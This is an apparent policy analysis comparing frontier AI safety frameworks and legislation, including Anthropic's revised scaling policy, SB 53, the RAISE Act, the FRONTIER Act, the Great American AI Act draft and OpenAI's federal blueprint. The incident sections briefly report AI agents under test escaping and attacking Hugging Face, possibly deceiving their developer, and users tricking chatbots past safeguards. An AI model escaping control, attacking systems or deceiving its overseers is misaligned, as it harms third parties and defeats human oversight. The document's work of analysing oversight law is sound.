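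Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 and explained it at length. Its earlier policy had implied that it would stop developing or releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptable, but the new version has no such language. Stronger security meant to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model used to be one of Anthropic's own commitments and is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Existing protections stayed in place. Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge was weaker than many readers believed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

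The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the option of a pause, but only one that competitors in several countries, including China, would join under verifiable terms.

### Whether companies kept their White House commitments

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments fall between company-drafted and independently drafted rules, since the government announced them and the companies agreed to them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored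 every company separately and agreed on about 76 percent of the scores before discussing the rest.

The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI met 83 percent, Anthropic 80 percent and Apple 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, entirely because Palantir has a zero in the first calculation and full marks in the second.

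Vaguely worded commitments did not tend to score lower. Companies averaged 55 percent on the vaguest one, which covered research into AI's risks to society and included a general promise to advance privacy and protect children. They averaged 35 percent on testing models by simulated attack, where the text named particular dangers to cover, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered them all.

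This is partly because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step where the text did not say how much was enough. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Vague promises were therefore easy to satisfy on paper and nearly impossible to measure. Vagueness did not guarantee a good score, however, since no company got the point for helping citizens to understand AI, which is also a loose aim.

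The scores reflect what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. The highest average, 92 percent for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because companies that produced neither received credit automatically. The study also has no baseline from before 2023, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour.

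### When the law makes a framework binding

SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish and follow a framework, and in December 2025 the company responded with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said this document would meet its legal obligations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and set out what the company believes best practice should be.

The compliance framework required by law is broader than the voluntary policy, both in the risks it covers and in what it counts as "catastrophic". It addresses cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. According to Williams and Freund, the 2026 voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. The voluntary policy also uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats, while the compliance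 documents use the lower threshold set by statute.

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". The law most strongly protects commitments that a company puts in its compliance framework. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic removed the implied pause from its voluntary policy. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may still apply to that policy, but the ban requires a company to be truthful about its plans, which is a weaker duty than having to carry them out.

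Even within a binding framework, how much a developer commits to depends heavily on its wording. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The state can try to enforce a developer's promise that "we will pause", but "we may consider pausing" commits the developer to very little. SB 53 lets developers choose their wording. The EU's code of practice gives them less room because it specifies criteria that a signatory's framework must meet.

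### The case for flexible frameworks

Companies argue that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which protections will be enough. A fixed rule could force developers to keep running a test that no longer reveals anything.

SaferAI's results support this argument for thresholds but not for oversight. A combination of the industry's best provisions would score only 39 percent on risk analysis, which includes thresholds. This suggests that good methods may not exist yet. The same combination would score 75 percent on governance, but the median company scores 20 percent. AI companies could appoint risk officers and auditors without new research, since banks and nuclear operators have had them for decades.

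Some companies had set more precise thresholds and then dropped them. xAI included specific capability thresholds in its published draft framework but left them out of the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. The draft thresholds may have been badly chosen, but technical uncertainty cannot explain why xAI did not say so.

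Anthropic's other argument is about competition. If a careful developer pauses and the rest continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Williams and Freund largely accept this, and think it better to drop a pledge openly than to keep one that the company would not honour. But the argument is against promises that bind a single company, and a law binding every frontier developer would avoid the problem. Anthropic comes close to saying so in its policy, where it writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. In the much milder federal proposal it restated in December 2025, Anthropic asked for published frameworks under "flexible, lightweight requirements". Williams and Freund conclude that the company lobbies for less than its reasoning supports.

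Anthropic also found that strict thresholds gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one, because that would trigger expensive protections or a pause. It responded by making the consequences less automatic. Letting an outside evaluator decide whether a model had crossed a threshold would also address the problem, because the evaluator would not pay for the protections.

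## Who is covered: thresholds and definitions side by side

A statute must define who it covers, unlike a safety framework that a company writes for itself. Legislators usually start with the amount of computation used to build a model, then add a test of the developer's finances so that small firms avoid the heavier duties.

### Two invented companies

Two invented companies show how these tests work. Developer A trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training) at a computing cost of $200 million. It earns $150 million a year and spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research. Developer B earns $2 billion a year but has never trained a frontier model from scratch. It spends $6 million on *distillation* of another firm's model, which means training a smaller model on the larger model's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. At the price A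 pays for computation, $6 million buys about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of what A used.

The table below applies nine texts to both companies. Two of the texts are Anthropic's. The earlier one, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, contains no numbers, only a list of measures that a definition should combine. The table's figures for it come from the announcement that accompanied it in July 2025, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2025), which offers them as examples discussed inside the company and invites start-ups to comment. The later one is a longer framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June.

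SB 53 is the table's civil society entry because three advocacy groups sponsored it. The table also includes a 2025 bill that would give the Department of Energy a role in evaluating advanced AI (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

| Text | Training computation (FLOP) | Money test | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic framework, July 2025 | No figure | Examples only: yearly revenue of about $100 million, or yearly research or capital spending of about $1 billion | Full duties | Unclear |
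| Anthropic framework, June 2026 | Over 10²⁵ | Yearly AI revenue over $500 million, or yearly AI research spending over $1 billion | Full duties | Just outside |
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Yearly revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Lighter duties | Outside |
| RAISE Act as passed | Over 10²⁶, or distilled from such a model | Training computation over $100 million for the model (over $5 million if distilled), and over $100 million in total for the developer | Full duties | Outside, though its model counts |
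| RAISE Act as amended | Over 10²⁶ | Yearly revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Lighter duties | Outside |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Over 10²⁶ | Yearly revenue over $50 million; upper tier over $500 million | Lower tier | Outside |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Over 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; top tier over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Middle tier | Outside |
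| Energy Department bill, 2025 | Over 10²⁶ | None reported | Full duties | Outside |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ | None | Full duties | Outside unless the European Commission designates its model |

Under SB 53, Developer A is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must report on new models and critical incidents, but it doesn't have to write a safety framework, and the clause on civil penalties doesn't apply to it. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as passed, would have imposed every duty on A because its training run cost more than 100 million dollars. The amended version, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopted SB 53's definitions and put A in the tier with fewer duties.

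The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would move A up again. A would have to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that A was following it. A would not face the more demanding assessment, in which a licensed organisation judges whether the framework is good enough, because that applies only to the top tier.

Almost none of the rules would cover Developer B. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computation, so the computation that the other firm used for the original model does not appear to count towards B's total. New York's legislature wrote a clause for distilled models, which would cover B's model if more than $5 million of the $6 million paid for the final training run. But the bill's duties applied only to "large developers", defined as those that had spent more than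 $100 million on training frontier models. B would have to distil 17 such models to reach that amount. The clause would mainly have stopped companies that were already large from treating their distilled models as exempt.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users, which makes the Act less predictable for B.

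### What each measure catches and misses

Developers can estimate computation before a training run starts, so they know their duties early. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, California's Department of Technology must consider this when it reviews the law's definitions, along with other criteria such as simplicity and whether outsiders can verify that a company qualifies. But computation is only a proxy for ability. A threshold based on it misses B, whose model may be nearly as capable as the original. The proxy also becomes less reliable as training methods improve, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. For this reason, Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

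The FRONTIER Act handles this problem badly. It lets a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, adjust the thresholds, but only upwards. Under the same clause, the official must set them to cover the developers and models that present catastrophic risk, allowing for advances in algorithms and hardware. Those advances are a reason to lower the computation threshold, which the official could not do. Anthropic's 2026 framework proposes a yearly review by an agency and does not limit it to raising the thresholds. Under the Energy Department bill, the Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

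*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) argues that statutory definitions matter more since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which stopped courts from deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The paper goes too far in suggesting that Congress can no longer let agencies define terms, since Congress can still expressly grant that power. But the decision does make the wording of such a grant important, and the grant in the FRONTIER Act uses the word "increase".

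Under the RAISE Act as passed, whether a model was covered depended mainly on its training cost. The developer would have calculated this from average American cloud prices at the start of the final training run, leaving out failed runs and earlier research. The law's reach would therefore have depended on market prices. At A's prices, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $67 million, so a model needs 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach the $100 million threshold. If prices halved, A's run would cost exactly $100 million and its model would no longer be covered, though it would be no safer.

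Revenue is easy to check and roughly indicates who can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory can train very capable models with investors' money before it has many customers. Revenue tests can also lag, because SB 53 uses the previous calendar year. If A's sales quadrupled in January, it would stay in the lighter tier until the following year. The FRONTIER Act uses figures recalculated every month. SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue and that of its affiliates, so a large bank that trained a frontier model would face the full duties at once. Anthropic's 2026 test counts only revenue from AI, so the bank might fall outside it unless it also spent heavily on AI research.

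A threshold based on research spending covers a laboratory before it has customers. However, outsiders can't easily verify a private company's spending, and the total depends on what counts as research. The FRONTIER Act includes development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for them. Anthropic does not define research and development, which might let a company near the threshold reclassify some of its computing costs.

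Anthropic's 2025 framework also lists "evaluation performance", meaning a model's results on tests of ability, which could catch B directly. But a model can't be tested until it exists, and its developer usually runs the tests. Anthropic's experience with its own policy is a warning against relying on this measure alone, because strict thresholds gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one.

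### Whether company thresholds are narrower

Anthropic's tests are broader than the enacted American laws in A's case, mainly because they join the revenue and spending tests with "or". A qualifies under the 2026 framework through its research spending, although its revenue is far below 500 million dollars. SB 53 has no spending test. The FRONTIER Act has one but joins it to a revenue test with "and", so a laboratory that spent billions and had almost no sales would not count as large. Anthropic's 2026 computation threshold is also a tenth of the American laws' figure and the same as the European one.

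Other companies would have fewer obligations under Anthropic's rules. Suppose a firm trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, earns $150 million a year and spends $600 million on research. It exceeds Anthropic's example revenue figure from 2025 but falls below both of the 2026 thresholds, so it would have no obligations under the 2026 rules. SB 53 would still require it to report incidents, because the law's lighter tier has no minimum revenue. The US House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (June 2026) would also cover this firm, but would exempt any developer with yearly revenue of $50 million or less.

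Company-drafted thresholds are not consistently narrower than independently drafted ones, at least in Anthropic's two frameworks. This is only weak evidence of generosity, because a developer that expects to exceed every threshold gives up nothing when a rule also covers its smaller rivals.

### The case for exempting small firms

Legislators and companies both defend exemptions as protecting competition. Some compliance costs, such as writing a framework and hiring an auditor, are similar for small and large laboratories, so equal duties would favour the companies already ahead. Anthropic wants to avoid burdening start-ups whose models pose little risk. Representative Scott Franklin made a similar case for the FRONTIER Act in a statement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. He said tying coverage to research spending would let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with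 federal red tape.

But a firm with low sales may still be able to build powerful models. A has modest revenue, yet its model is at three times the usual American computation threshold, and it spends 1.2 billion dollars on research, so it can afford to write a safety framework. The competition argument is convincing for firms that spend little, but not for firms like A. Spending tracks danger better than revenue does, though B shows that it is not a complete answer, and later developers may reach today's abilities with much less money. In SB 53's findings, the legislature concedes that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

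### Which models and which catastrophes

The definition of an AI model matters less than the thresholds, but it can change which models are covered in edge cases. SB 53 covers only *foundation models*, which are trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. The RAISE Act as passed had no such limit, so a very large model built only to design proteins could have counted in New York but not in California. New York's text also describes AI in terms of "human-defined objectives", while California's covers "explicit or implicit objectives", which more easily includes a model that pursues goals nobody gave it. Cavello and colleagues use the addition of "implicit objectives" as an example of how a small change in wording can alter a law's interpretation. Anthropic's frameworks do not define an AI model.

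Definitions of catastrophic risk have larger effects, because they determine what a developer must look for.

| Text | Size of harm | Listed causes | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic framework, July 2025 | No figure | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; models doing significant harm against their developers' and users' intentions | None |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Expert-level help with the same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks and certain crimes by a model without human oversight; escape from control | Information already public; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute; falls in share value |
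| RAISE Act as passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | The same four kinds of weapon; crimes by a model acting alone | Most harm that another person inflicts |
| Great American AI Act draft | As SB 53, but not limited to one incident | As SB 53, except that help with weapons counts only if it is not publicly available | Lawful federal activity |
| FRONTIER Act | As SB 53 | As the June draft, plus help with cyber weapons | As SB 53 |
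| Anthropic framework, June 2026 | "Significant", with a note recommending SB 53's definition | Priorities: biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that worsens these | None of its own |

The most important difference between the lists concerns cyberattacks. SB 53 covers an attack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but it does not clearly cover one in which a criminal directs a model step by step to shut down a power grid. The FRONTIER Act closes this gap by adding cyber weapons to the weapons a model might help someone develop. Anthropic's 2026 framework also lists offensive cyber operations, which its 2025 text did not. But Anthropic removed chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons from the risks that developers would have to test for, although its recommended definition of catastrophic risk still includes them.

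The EU AI Act defines systemic risk much more broadly and sets no minimum number of victims. The definition includes serious effects on public health, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. None of the American texts in the table, whoever wrote them, treats discrimination or loss of privacy as a catastrophic risk.

Most of the American texts also require the risk to be "foreseeable and material", which excludes remote possibilities but does not require harm to be imminent. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic's October draft would require imminence before a model could be blocked, a stricter condition that could exclude help with a weapon that takes months to build.

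### When an exclusion matters more than a number

Suppose someone uses A's model to make a pathogen and kills 10,000 people. It makes no difference whether the threshold is 50 victims or 100. Under the RAISE Act as passed, the harm would still have counted only if A's activities were a substantial factor in causing it, A could reasonably have prevented or reduced it, and the killer's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of what A did. The last condition is very hard to meet. If ten million people use a model and one of them commits mass murder, A may have foreseen the possibility, but few people would call it probable.

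An earlier version of the New York bill had a far easier test, which counted the harm if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to inflict it. Replacing that test probably removed more misuse from the bill than doubling the required number of victims would have. The amended Act has no "probable consequence" condition, as Gluck notes, so in this respect it is broader than the version it replaced.

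SB 53 could also miss a category of risk because it excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a "substantially similar form". Most of the facts needed to make a pathogen may already be in scientific papers, but a model can find them, correct the errors and put the steps in order. A developer could argue that the information was already public, and a regulator could reply that the finished instructions were not. The number of possible victims would not affect that dispute. However, the exclusion does not count other foundation models as sources, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's, which some voluntary frameworks allow.

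For cyberattacks, whether a law counts a fall in share price as damage may matter more than its billion-dollar threshold. An attack could cut a company's market value by ten billion dollars while destroying little property. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all exclude that loss, so the attack might not count as a catastrophe.

### What counts as an incident

Anthropic's 2025 framework did not require companies to report incidents, so it did not need to define them. The later texts can be compared by applying them to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, assuming that the models involved were large enough to be covered and that nobody was hurt.

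SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes injury, so the attack did not count on that ground. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, published shortly before the attack, kept that requirement but dropped the injury requirement for theft of model weights. The attack could still have counted under either text if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

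The FRONTIER Act does not require loss of control to cause injury, so it would probably have covered the attack. The federal draft that preceded it would probably have covered the attack too, but it also counted any failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, that phrase would include every time a user tricked a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, and regulators might have struggled to find the serious reports among the trivial ones. The US House of Representatives bill drops the phrase.

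The RAISE Act as passed instead covered incidents in which a model acted without a user's request or important controls failed, but only if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. A model's escape onto the internet, followed by an attack on another company, would probably have qualified. The amended Act uses the same incident definition as SB 53, so New York's shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference.

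## OpenAI's federal blueprint beside the first congressional draft

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal AI law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is dated 2 June. The draft Great American AI Act has the same date, and Obernolte and Trahan released it two days later, so neither document was written in response to the published version of the other. The blueprint gives OpenAI's position in June, which the company changed in September.

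The congressional draft is 269 pages long, though most of its rules for frontier developers are in the first title. OpenAI's blueprint is a short policy paper without statutory language or numerical thresholds. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a markup of the blueprint from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes the two easier to compare. It goes through the blueprint provision by provision and examines what Congress would have to build to make each one work.

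In the table below, a difference is one of substance if it would remain after someone turned the blueprint into a bill, filling in the missing details, and one of form otherwise.

| Subject | OpenAI's blueprint | Great American AI Act draft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before release | Compulsory for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready | Voluntary | Substance |
| Power to block a release | None | None | None |
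| Audits of large developers | Yearly, on compliance, plus separate technical assessments | Every six months, on compliance and on whether protections are adequate | Substance |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences" | Up to $1 million per violation, counted daily | Form |
| Incident reports | Deployed models; no deadline | All frontier models; 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Substance on scope, form on deadline |
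| Whistleblowers | Reports of severe risks, safety failures or illegal acts | Reports of violations of federal AI law | Substance |
| Life of CAISI | Permanent | Three years | Substance |
| State laws displaced | Those on "the same frontier safety risks"; no end date | Those "specifically regulating" model development; three years | Substance on scope, unclear on duration |

### Government tests and private auditors

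OpenAI wants CAISI to test the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them.

OpenAI asked for a stricter duty on model evaluation than the US House of Representatives draft proposed. Under the draft, CAISI could evaluate American models but could not compel a company to hand one over. Anything a company shared voluntarily would stay confidential unless the company agreed to release it, and no government could use it to regulate that company's activity.

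The legislators relied instead on private auditors, which they called independent verification organisations. CAISI would license them, and every large developer would have to hire one. The audits would follow a fixed calendar, regardless of when models are released. If an auditor finished its work in January and the company released a much stronger model in March, the next regular audit would be in July. CAISI's director could order an extra audit, and the auditor would have to report within seven days of concluding that its January findings no longer held. But nobody outside the company would have to test the new model before its release. Under OpenAI's scheme, CAISI would test the model before release if the agency had the capacity.

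*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, defends private auditors as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". OpenAI also wants private assessors, certified by CAISI. Khan doubts that either scheme is necessary yet. Governments use private assessors when officials have too much work, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess them directly, perhaps sooner, and the companies would not be paying their own examiners.

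### If CAISI lacks capacity

OpenAI would give CAISI a statutory deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. There is a reasonable case for a deadline, since an understaffed agency could otherwise delay a useful model for months. But under OpenAI's rule, models are most likely to be released before their evaluations are finished when CAISI is busiest, which could happen if several companies release models at once. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. This would also prevent endless delay, so OpenAI's worry about slow officials does not justify automatic permission.

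A shortage of staff could delay the licensing of auditors under the congressional draft. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to establish CAISI in law and three more months to appoint its director. The director would then have about seven months to write licensing rules, consult the public on them and approve auditors before large developers had to hire one. The draft does not say what a developer should do if no licensed auditor exists by then.

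Trahan's office puts CAISI's current funding at $15 million a year, and the draft authorises $100 million. According to Khan, the main constraints at that level would be the cost of scarce experts and classified computing facilities, not the computation for running tests. The draft lets CAISI pay experts above normal government rates, but it also closes CAISI after three years unless Congress acts, which may make researchers hesitate to leave well-paid company jobs to work there.

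### Whether anyone could stop a release

OpenAI says CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments". Khan accepts that this avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public, but considers it the weakest part of the design for dealing with catastrophic risks. Publishing CAISI's warning does not stop the release, and a later lawsuit cannot undo mass deaths.

The congressional draft contains no veto either, but it offers an indirect way to block a release. A large developer would have to follow its own published safety framework, and the federal Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction ordering it to comply. If the framework firmly promised not to release a model above some danger threshold, a court could hold the company to that promise.

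Within days of both texts' release, the government stopped a model anyway. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock, who writes for the legal research group LawAI, calls this in effect a licensing regime, with no due process for the company. Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor the draft's frontier provisions include a procedure for such an emergency.

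### Who judges whether a risk is acceptable

The yearly audit OpenAI proposes would check whether a company had followed the rules and its own framework. The company would explain why any remaining risks were "appropriately managed". Separate technical assessments would go further, with assessors reporting to CAISI on how well safeguards worked, including for powerful models that a company used only internally. But OpenAI does not propose that anyone outside a company be responsible for ruling that its protections are inadequate.

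The draft gives that job to the auditor and defines protection as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This departs further from state law than the frequency of the audits does, because SB 53 lets each developer choose its own limit.

The test is looser than it sounds, however. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $2 billion. The draft sets no maximum risk and doesn't specify how to weigh deaths against economic gains or whether a developer's profits count as benefits.

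The draft also leaves unclear what would happen to a company that failed the test. As Bullock notes, a developer could be penalised for not hiring an auditor or for refusing access to records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. It would have to report which corrections it had made, "if any". The draft requires CAISI's director to write rules on circumstances "mandating corrective action", but that phrase could refer to auditors rather than developers, and the penalty clause does not mention those rules. Even the auditor's duty to alert the Attorney General to an imminent catastrophe applies only if the developer has broken the auditing section. According to Bullock, Trahan's office signalled that it might fix the enforcement gap.

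### Penalties, incidents and whistleblowers

OpenAI's blueprint doesn't specify a penalty amount or an enforcer, which is normal for a blueprint. The draft lets the federal Attorney General sue, along with state attorneys general who opt in. A federal suit would suspend a state's suit over the same violations. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the draft's penalties may be milder than the states', partly because New York and Illinois allow up to three million dollars for repeat violations. But the draft counts each day as a separate violation, so a company that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to 30 million dollars. For a continuing failure, that may well be harsher than state law.

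OpenAI's blueprint would require reports of critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", whereas the congressional draft also covers models that a company uses only internally. A month later, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. A duty limited to deployed models might not have covered that attack if a model involved had not yet been released. Khan points to a different gap, which is that once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see what other people do with them.

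Congress has struggled to define a reportable incident before. In 2022 it passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and Khan notes that the definition was still unsettled four years later. OpenAI leaves "critical safety incident" undefined, as well as "severe risk", a term on which its proposals on evaluations and whistleblowers depend.

OpenAI's whistleblower proposal is broader than the draft's. The draft would protect an engineer who reports that a company has ignored its published safety framework, because ignoring the framework would violate federal law. But if the engineer reports a dangerous experiment that breaks no law, only OpenAI's version offers protection. Bullock considers this gap a serious defect in the draft, because legal work on frontier models could still endanger the public. A Senate bill called the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover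 reports of "substantial and specific" dangers. Obernolte had sponsored a House bill of the same name, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists among the measures he and Trahan incorporated into the draft.

The draft specifies remedies that OpenAI leaves open. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, and an employer could not force the dispute into private arbitration. The protection has no expiry date, so it would outlast the rest of the frontier rules. But once the transparency and auditing sections lapsed, workers would have fewer federal AI violations to report.

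### Reverse federalism and what Illinois added

OpenAI uses the term *reverse federalism* for a process in which states develop similar laws and Congress then turns their common rules into a national law that displaces the state versions. The company saw the California and New York laws and Illinois SB 315 as evidence of a consensus among states. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer urged more states to copy the shared elements, which would create a national standard in practice before Congress acted.

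Lehane identifies three such elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Only Illinois requires the audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted standards and best practices. "Consensus" therefore overstates how far the states agree on audits, though OpenAI chose the strictest state's rule when it could have left audits out.

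Bullock thinks the Illinois provisions are well designed but hard for a state to run. The law gives officials no explicit rulemaking power, and each company pays its own auditor, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient. The congressional draft addresses this incentive by licensing auditors and setting conflict-of-interest rules. CAISI would have to revoke an auditor's licence if the models the auditor approved turned out to fail the acceptable-risk test.

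Illinois also followed New York in requiring incident reports within 72 hours, and it makes companies tell employees about their whistleblower rights and provide an anonymous internal channel, as California does. Lehane includes whistleblower protection in his requirements for a federal law but not in his three elements for states, so a state that copied only those elements would have a weaker law than Illinois has.

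OpenAI gives several reasons for wanting a single standard. According to Lehane, different state laws are hard for regulators to enforce, confuse consumers, and take money that developers, especially small ones, could spend on safety. The federal government also has classified information and specialists that states lack. Finally, the United States could use a national law as the basis for an international framework.

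The expertise argument is persuasive for testing, since a state office can hardly assess how useful a model would be to a weapons programme. It is less persuasive for published documents and incident reports, which California already handles. The argument about small developers is weaker still, because all three state laws apply their main duties only to companies with large revenues.

Reverse federalism also contains a tension. OpenAI praises states as "laboratories of democracy", but Lehane warns them against "policy creep" beyond the common elements. Audits are one of those elements only because Illinois went further than California had.

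### What each version would displace

OpenAI proposes that federal law displace state laws only on the risks it covers, and only once a "comprehensive federal framework" is in place. Khan warns that a vague phrase like "the same frontier safety risks" would lead to years of lawsuits. More urgently, Congress could displace the state laws before CAISI had working tests or auditors, leaving no functioning rules. OpenAI's condition could prevent this, but OpenAI does not specify whether a framework is "in place" when the president signs it or when it works.

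The congressional draft would preempt state rules as soon as it took effect, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Both the preemption and those duties would expire after three years, so companies might be under the main federal duties for only two of the three years in which states could not enforce their own.

The draft would also displace a wider range of state laws than OpenAI's proposal. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI's proposal should leave it in place because it isn't about catastrophic risk, but the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists it among the laws the draft would displace. The same list includes part of SB 942, which requires large AI services to mark AI-generated images, audio and video.

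Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and does not list them among the preempted laws. The practical effect would be similar to preemption, because states could no longer enforce much of their own legislation, although their attorneys general could help enforce the federal version. Because the draft preserves laws on activities after a model's release, a state might try to keep its incident-reporting rules. The draft also preserves laws that apply generally, such as civil rights law, and ordinary injury claims under state common law.

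Bullock expects courts to read the clause more broadly than its wording suggests. "Development" includes training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a law about chatbots for children if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks they would almost certainly strike down a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

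### Objections to the congressional draft

Industry groups were divided over the draft. NetChoice, a technology trade association, told the Washington Examiner that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). Developers could impose security and confidentiality rules on auditors but would still have to provide unredacted records. Two other trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward" but did not say which provisions OpenAI would change.

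The Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, liked the auditors but wanted states to keep leading on AI protections. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". This is accurate for state laws on model development, but the draft preserves state laws on use and general conduct.

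The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense. The draft would have required employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, but disclosure would not save jobs, and the unions objected to blocking state laws that might do more.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House was sceptical of any approach that placed strict requirements on companies.

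### LawAI's case against passing it as written

Bullock's criticism carries more weight because Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet introduced. Its main advantage over the state laws was that the Commerce Department could use rulemaking to set minimum quality standards for companies' frameworks. California can do little if a company publishes a framework that mentions every required subject but explains almost nothing, as Bullock says xAI did. The draft would also start building expertise in the federal government, which may need years to prepare for more serious regulation.

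Even so, Bullock judged that the draft as written would do more harm than good. The greatest harm would be the loss of state laws that might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models became more dangerous. States had found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a national law written for the risks of 2026 might stay in place long after it became inadequate.

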